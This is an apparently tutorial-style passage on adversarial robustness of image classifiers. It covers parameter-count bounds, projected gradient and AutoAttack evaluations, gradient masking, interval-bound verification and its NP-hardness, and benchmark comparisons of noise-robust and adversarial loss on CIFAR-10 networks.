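In these tasks, the difficulty is finding the robust classifier. In Construction 2, even someone who knows g exactly can't build a fast robust classifier, because evaluating g takes too long.

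### How much capacity robustness takes

Nakkiran's examples use linear classifiers and arbitrary programs, and neither shows how large a neural network must be. Later papers have counted parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) obtained the result closest to Construction 2 in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They place inputs on a grid in the first n − 1 coordinates and give each grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier that uses only this coordinate has a standard loss of zero. An adversary can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2, and the classifier must then encode the label of every grid point to classify the inputs correctly.

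The grid points are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. But a network with few parameters can't represent most labellings, so for some labelling its adversarial loss stays above a fixed constant. The number of parameters needed grows exponentially with n. For 3,072 coordinates and classes 0.2 apart, it exceeds 10³⁵⁰, ignoring a constant factor.

Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Li and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a suitable surface of dimension k, the required size is roughly exponential in k instead of n, and that some data on such surfaces require exponential size. The improvement assumes a weaker adversary, whose changes must keep the input on the surface. Typical attacks on images aren't restricted in this way.

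Fitting the training set robustly takes far fewer parameters. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from an accurate but fragile classifier and modify it to always give the correct label near the N training examples. This adds only about N·n parameters. The new classifier has low standard loss and low adversarial loss on the training set, but its adversarial loss on new examples remains high. Networks trained on attacked images often behave the same way.

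*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) examines how the number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on the ratio of the allowed change to half the distance between the closest examples with different labels. For l2 changes with a very small ratio, about √N parameters are enough, as for ordinary fitting, and the requirement grows with the ratio. With 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 size, "very small" means below about 7 in 100 million.

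For changes in the cube, they show that some data sets require a first layer of at least n units (or N − 1, if that is smaller) once the ratio exceeds 1/2. For CIFAR-10 images, that is 3,072 units. A first layer with 16 filters at each of the 1,024 pixel positions has 16,384 units, so this requirement alone can't explain poor robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied smoothness instead of adversarial loss. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the network's output changes with the input. If a network with P parameters fits N noisy training examples more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithms,

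L ≥ √(N·n / P).

A smooth fit therefore needs about N·n parameters, although about N are enough for a fit without smoothness.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are coin tosses. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, a property called isoperimetry, so the chance that a given function fits all N labels is at most about exp(−N·n/L²). A network with P parameters can represent roughly eᴾ noticeably different functions, so P must be at least about N·n/L² for one of them to fit.

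Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with published results on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If the digits vary in 15 to 150 directions, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it predicts 10 to 100 billion, whereas robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The comparison is highly speculative, as they say, because they had to guess the number of directions, the law uses l2 distance while the experiments used l-infinity distance, and a small Lipschitz constant is not the same as a low adversarial loss.

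The law also assumes isoperimetry. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the bound L ≥ √(N/P) up to constants, which does not depend on n, so about N parameters may be enough for some data.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to connect the law to error on new examples, a problem Bubeck and Sellke had left open. They show that a smooth function that fits the noise in its training labels must do worse under attack on new examples than on the training set. From this they derive a lower bound on L that grows like N^(1/n). With 50,000 images and 3,072 coordinates, N^(1/n) is 1.004, so the bound hardly depends on the amount of data. The link between the law and adversarial loss is still mostly a conjecture.

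### From constructed tasks to photographs

One constructed task is enough to refute a general claim. Construction 1 refutes the claims that a classifier with low standard and noise-robust loss must have low adversarial loss, and that a trade-off among the classifiers people have tried must come from the data. But such a task can't show how often its mechanism occurs in photographs. Each of the four explanations is provably correct in some task, so the proofs alone aren't enough to choose between them.

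We can still check whether real data have the properties a proof relies on. Construction 1 relies on coordinates that take only two values. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave it almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The construction's mechanism therefore also occurs in handwritten digits. Rounding isn't an option for photographs, because their intermediate pixel values carry necessary information.

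Robustness can also be checked on the training set. In Construction 1, linear classifiers fail under attack even on the training examples, provided there are enough of them. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of the test images, so it was not too simple to fit its data. This result is consistent with both a shortage of training data and Li and Li's account, in which a network of moderate size memorises the training examples because a robust rule would take far more parameters.

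The exponential version of Construction 2 is the least plausible for photographs. People recognise a horse in a fraction of a second, so the label can't be average-case hard for a machine with the resources of a human brain. A version in which the label is hard only for networks of a certain size could still apply.

A network may also be large enough to be robust but not become so in training. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that this can happen because networks trained to minimise ordinary training error learn simple features first and neglect complex robust ones. Nakkiran had earlier noted that gradient descent might find only simple networks even when robust ones exist.

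Each explanation can also account for part of the problem. If the 90% ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for CIFAR-10 is right, the first explanation accounts for the remaining 10%, because no classifier can recover a label that the image no longer supports. Most of the gap below 90% would then come from limits on data and network size.

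## Estimating the three losses for a trained network

In the constructed tasks, we could calculate each loss because D was fully specified and the classifiers were simple. For a neural network trained on photographs, we have only a test set and a classifier with millions of parameters. Noise-robust loss is still almost as easy to estimate as standard loss. Adversarial loss is much harder to estimate because it depends on the worst point of each cube. In practice, we can only bound it, from below with attacks and from above with proofs.

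### Sampling error under random noise

With one noisy copy of each test example, the estimate of noise-robust loss has the same margin of error as the estimate of standard loss. For a loss of 7% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points.

We can also draw k changes for each of the m test examples. If s is the share of an example's cube on which f is wrong, the variance of the estimate is

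( Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]/k ) / m.

The first term comes from differences between examples and the second from randomness in the draws, so extra draws reduce only the second. If f is wrong on 7% of every cube, 100 draws per image cut the standard error from 0.26 to 0.026 percentage points. If f is wrong throughout 7% of the cubes and right throughout the others, the standard error stays at 0.26 points however many changes we draw. The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so the method works as well for large photographs as for inputs with three coordinates.

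Estimates for a single example are cruder. If f is right on all k draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below about 3/k, which is 3% for 100 draws.

### Why random draws miss the worst change

In the linear example with 3,072 equal weights, the adversary needs only half its budget to erase the margin of 48, but a random change causes an error with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁵. A computer that had tested a billion random changes a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found no error, even though the example counts as a full error in the adversarial loss.

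Taking the worst of many random perturbations barely improves the estimate of the adversarial loss. In the same example, the worst of a billion random perturbations lowers the margin by about 6, while the adversary lowers it by 96.

### Projected gradient ascent

Attacks do better because they use the network's gradient. Like training, an attack works with a smooth loss L, such as cross-entropy, instead of the 0-1 loss. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient ascent, which works as follows:

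1. Draw a random starting change Δ from the cube.
2. Compute the gradient of L at x + Δ, which shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any coordinate of Δ that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether f mislabels x + Δ.

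For a linear classifier, the step directions never change, so every coordinate moves to its worst limit and stays there. This takes at most eight steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. In a neural network, the gradient changes from step to step, so more steps and more random starts can find more errors, but no fixed number guarantees finding the maximum.

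A successful attack proves that the example counts towards the adversarial loss, but a failed attack does not rule this out. The share of test examples that an attack makes the network misclassify is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial loss, apart from sampling error.

Evaluations on images also keep every pixel between 0 and 1, which Nakkiran's formulas don't require. This restricts the adversary, so it can't raise the adversarial loss, but it can raise the noise-robust loss. If we clip noisy pixels to the valid range, a black pixel can only become brighter, and its average change is ε/4 instead of zero. For an entirely black image and 3,072 weights of 1, clipped noise with ε = 8/255 raises the weighted sum by about 24, while unclipped noise typically moves it by about 1 in either direction.

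In benchmarks with more than two labels, an attack can target each wrong label in turn, because predicting any of them counts as an error.

### Weak attacks make a network look robust

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. The network's adversarial loss was the same each time, but the attacks with more steps raised the lower bound on it from 43.9% to 54.2%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one random start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

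They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on a few images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

The smooth loss an attack uses can matter more than its number of steps. For the benchmark PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with Robey and colleagues' method, which minimises the average loss over the worst part of the noise. The network's accuracy was 41.8% under a 10-step projected gradient attack and 33.5% under a 20-step one, but 0% under a 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. The 10-step attack alone would have given an estimated adversarial loss of 58%, when the true value was 100%.

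Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient doesn't lead to its errors. For example, if an ordinary network is changed to first round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255, its answers on image files stay the same, because their pixels already have such values. An adversary who changes pixels by whole multiples of 1/255 is also as successful as before. But the rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient ascent never leaves its random starting point. The attack then measures the noise-robust loss, with one random draw per image.

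Very confident networks cause a similar problem. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its labels, but it can make the probability it assigns to the correct label round to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such failures without manual tuning. It combines four attacks: APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*).

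APGD-CE is projected gradient ascent on the cross-entropy with an adjustable step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, which is the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change this loss, because the constant cancels.

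FAB searches for the closest misclassified image instead of the highest loss. It treats the decision boundary as flat, moves to it, and repeats the calculation from there while staying close to the original image. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that increase the loss. Because it uses no gradients, it can still make progress against a network with a rounding step.

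AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if f labels it correctly under all four attacks. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

The result is still a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Talluri also cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that found more errors than AutoAttack in 16 of 20 defended models.

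### Interval bounds

An upper bound requires a proof that f is right at every point of the cube. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values for each unit of the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

which outputs +1 if the score a + b − 1 is positive. The example is (1, 0) with label +1, so its score is 1.

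With ε = 0.2, x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are then at least 0.6, so a and b are too, and the score is at least 0.2. This short calculation proves that f classifies every point in the cube correctly.

With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a and b of at least 0.4 and a score of at least −0.2, which doesn't prove that f is right for every perturbation. But f is still right for all of them, because a and b stay positive, so x₂ cancels and the score is 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.4. The interval bound is lower than the true minimum because it adds the lowest a, at x₂ = −0.3, to the lowest b, at x₂ = 0.3, and x₂ can't have both values at once.

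We can repair the proof by splitting the cube at x₂ = 0. If x₂ is at least 0, then a is at least 0.7 and b at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the other half. The computation grows quickly with splitting, however, since halving each of 3,072 coordinates once produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

For a linear classifier, interval bounds give the exact worst-case margin, which is margin − ε‖w‖₁. In deep networks, the bounds usually become looser with each layer unless the training method keeps the intervals narrow.

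### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete for networks made of units like a and b. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A short argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a list of logical conditions such as "A or not B or C", each with three different variables. Give the network one input t per variable and choose the cube so that each t ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The score is the sum of

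- min(t, 1 − t) for each variable, which is zero only if t is exactly 0 or 1;
- max(0, 1 − t_A − (1 − t_B) − t_C) for the condition above, and a similar term for every other condition. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is zero if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.

The network can compute the first kind of term as t − max(0, 2t − 1). If some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition, the score is 0 at the matching corner of the cube. If no assignment does, the score is at least 1 everywhere, because at least one condition fails when every t is rounded to 0 or 1. The term for that condition is at least 1 minus the total distance its three variables moved, and the variables' own terms add that distance back.

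If f gives the wrong label wherever the score is below 1/2, then f is wrong somewhere in the cube exactly when the conditions have a solution. Deciding whether they have one is NP-complete. About 10,000 random draws are enough to estimate the same network's noise-robust loss to within a percentage point.

This hardness result applies to worst-case networks, so proofs can still succeed for many examples. Suppose an attack causes errors on 500 of 1,000 test images, and proofs rule out errors on 350 of the others. The adversarial loss on these images is then between 50% and 65%, because the remaining 150 images are undecided.

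The share of examples with such a proof is the certified accuracy. In 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 40%, for a network with a standard accuracy of only about 55%. Proofs also depend on the software that checks them. Talluri mentions SoundnessBench, a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Noise and attacks on the same networks

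Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes the figures needed to compare the three losses on the same network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, in several ways and tested each version on 100 noisy copies of every image.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Survival under uniform noise (0.03) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
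| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Min-max | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise radius of 0.03 is 8/255, rounded. The min-max training used attacks of up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the test attacks presumably had the same limit.

The two accuracies of 0% cannot go any lower, so the adversarial loss in those two cases is 100% on these test images. For the min-max network, the adversarial loss is at least 53.66%, and a better attack might show that it is higher.

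"Survival" is the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly, averaged only over images it labels correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues leave out the other images because a wrong answer that withstands noise isn't a meaningful kind of robustness. Noise-robust loss includes those images but counts such answers as errors, so it doesn't treat them as robustness either.

We can convert one measure into the other. The ordinary network labels at least 94.85% · 97.64% = 92.6% of all noisy copies correctly, so its noise-robust loss is at most 7.4%. The loss could be lower because noise may correct some of the images that the network otherwise gets wrong. The same calculation gives these upper limits for four noise radii:

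| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 27.7% | 41.5% | 55.4% |
| On uniform noise | 6.7% | 14.4% | 22.5% | 33.6% |
| On Gaussian noise | 7.2% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Min-max | 16.5% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 20.5% |

### Does min-max training improve noise robustness "for free"?

Min-max training seems to improve noise robustness as a side effect, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for noise.

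The survival figures support the "for free" claim, but the noise-robust loss at 0.03 does not. The min-max network has by far the highest upper limit on this loss, at 16.5%. Its loss would match that of the network trained on uniform noise only if the noise corrected about 60% of the images it mislabels without noise. The noise changes fewer than 0.4% of its correct answers, so its true loss is probably close to 16.5%.

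At 0.12, nearly four times the training limit, the min-max network misclassifies fewer noisy copies than the network trained on uniform noise. The noise-trained network gets at least 27.8% of noisy copies wrong, counting only the images it labels correctly without noise. The min-max network gets at most 20.5% of all noisy copies wrong.

However, the network trained on Gaussian noise has almost the same upper limit at 0.12 and much lower ones at the smaller radii. Its standard accuracy is 93.3%, nearly ten points higher than the min-max network's. All four networks made more errors under the benchmark's Gaussian noise than under uniform noise of the same nominal radius, so the Gaussian training noise was probably stronger than the uniform training noise. Much of the min-max network's advantage over the network trained on uniform noise may therefore be due to the uniform noise being weak.

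Other versions of min-max training do better. One trains on attacks that change the network's output as much as possible, instead of attacks that maximise the loss on the true label. Its upper limits are 12.8% at 0.03 and 17.1% at 0.12, and the second figure is lower than any in the table.

The upper limits on noise-robust loss also depend on the network. For a large vision transformer already trained on other images, the limits at 0.12 were 13.3% with ordinary training, 10.9% with training on uniform noise and 14.4% with min-max training. With ordinary training, its noise-robust loss was at most 2.2% at 0.03, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

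The claim holds in a narrower sense. Someone who needs min-max training to resist attackers also gets a network whose correct answers rarely change under noise. For the ResNet-18, min-max training lowers standard accuracy by 11 points and makes each pass through the data take ten times as long. Someone concerned only about sensor noise would do better to train on noise of a suitable strength.

In the benchmark's figures on overfitting, Zhang and colleagues report that the min-max network's survival at 0.03 was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. This is impossible if survival on test images was 99.63%, so the overfitting figures presumably include misclassified images. Under a 20-step attack, accuracy was 25 points higher on training images, so adversarial loss also has to be estimated on examples not used in training.

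### The leading networks and their standard accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks listed on RobustBench with ordinary ones. As of July 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its standard loss was therefore 6.4%, its adversarial loss at least 24.7% and its boundary risk at least 18.3%. The leading robust accuracy had risen from 45.8% in 2017 but was still well below the predicted ceiling of about 90%.

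The newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leading entry may not be the most robust network anyone has trained. Progress on harder tasks has been more limited. The leader on CIFAR-100 had 75.1% standard accuracy and 44.8% robust accuracy at the same ε. On ImageNet, with half that ε, the figures were 78.8% and 62.1%.

The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison had an average standard accuracy of 87.5%. The best ordinary network reached 99.5%, which is 12.0 points higher, but part of that gap comes from differences in design. The average gap was 7.6 points when each network was compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match.

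The matched networks can still differ in training data and other details of training, so comparing them doesn't quite isolate the effect of min-max training, although Bunzel presents it as doing so. Zhang and colleagues' 11-point gap is a cleaner measurement, but it covers only one network design and one basic version of min-max training.

The ten most robust networks had an average standard accuracy of 93.7%, well above the average for all 98. So across published networks, higher robust accuracy doesn't go with lower standard accuracy. This is compatible with the theoretical trade-offs, because larger networks and more training data can improve both accuracies.

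### Classifiers that use random numbers

Classifiers that draw random numbers at prediction time need a separate comparison. The gradient for one draw may be misleading for the next, so attacks on these classifiers average the gradient over many draws.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a classifier, built from units that behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states and trained without attacks. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8%. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 draws, its accuracy at 8/255 was 76.6%, slightly above the RobustBench leader's figure.

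A simpler attack reduced the oscillator classifier's accuracy further, to 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues computed the changes on an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, and applied them to the classifier. An attack computed on the classifier itself should lower accuracy at least as much, so the averaged attack must have missed many harmful changes. Habibi and colleagues therefore don't treat 76.6% as the worst-case accuracy. The classifier's adversarial loss is at least 29.4%, and counting an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks would probably raise this bound.

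Earlier randomised defences have failed more severely. Diffusion-based purification uses an image generator to clean each input before classification, and one such method had reached 71.3% under a comparable attack. Talluri recounts that the robustness of such methods collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients through the generator correctly and used enough random draws.
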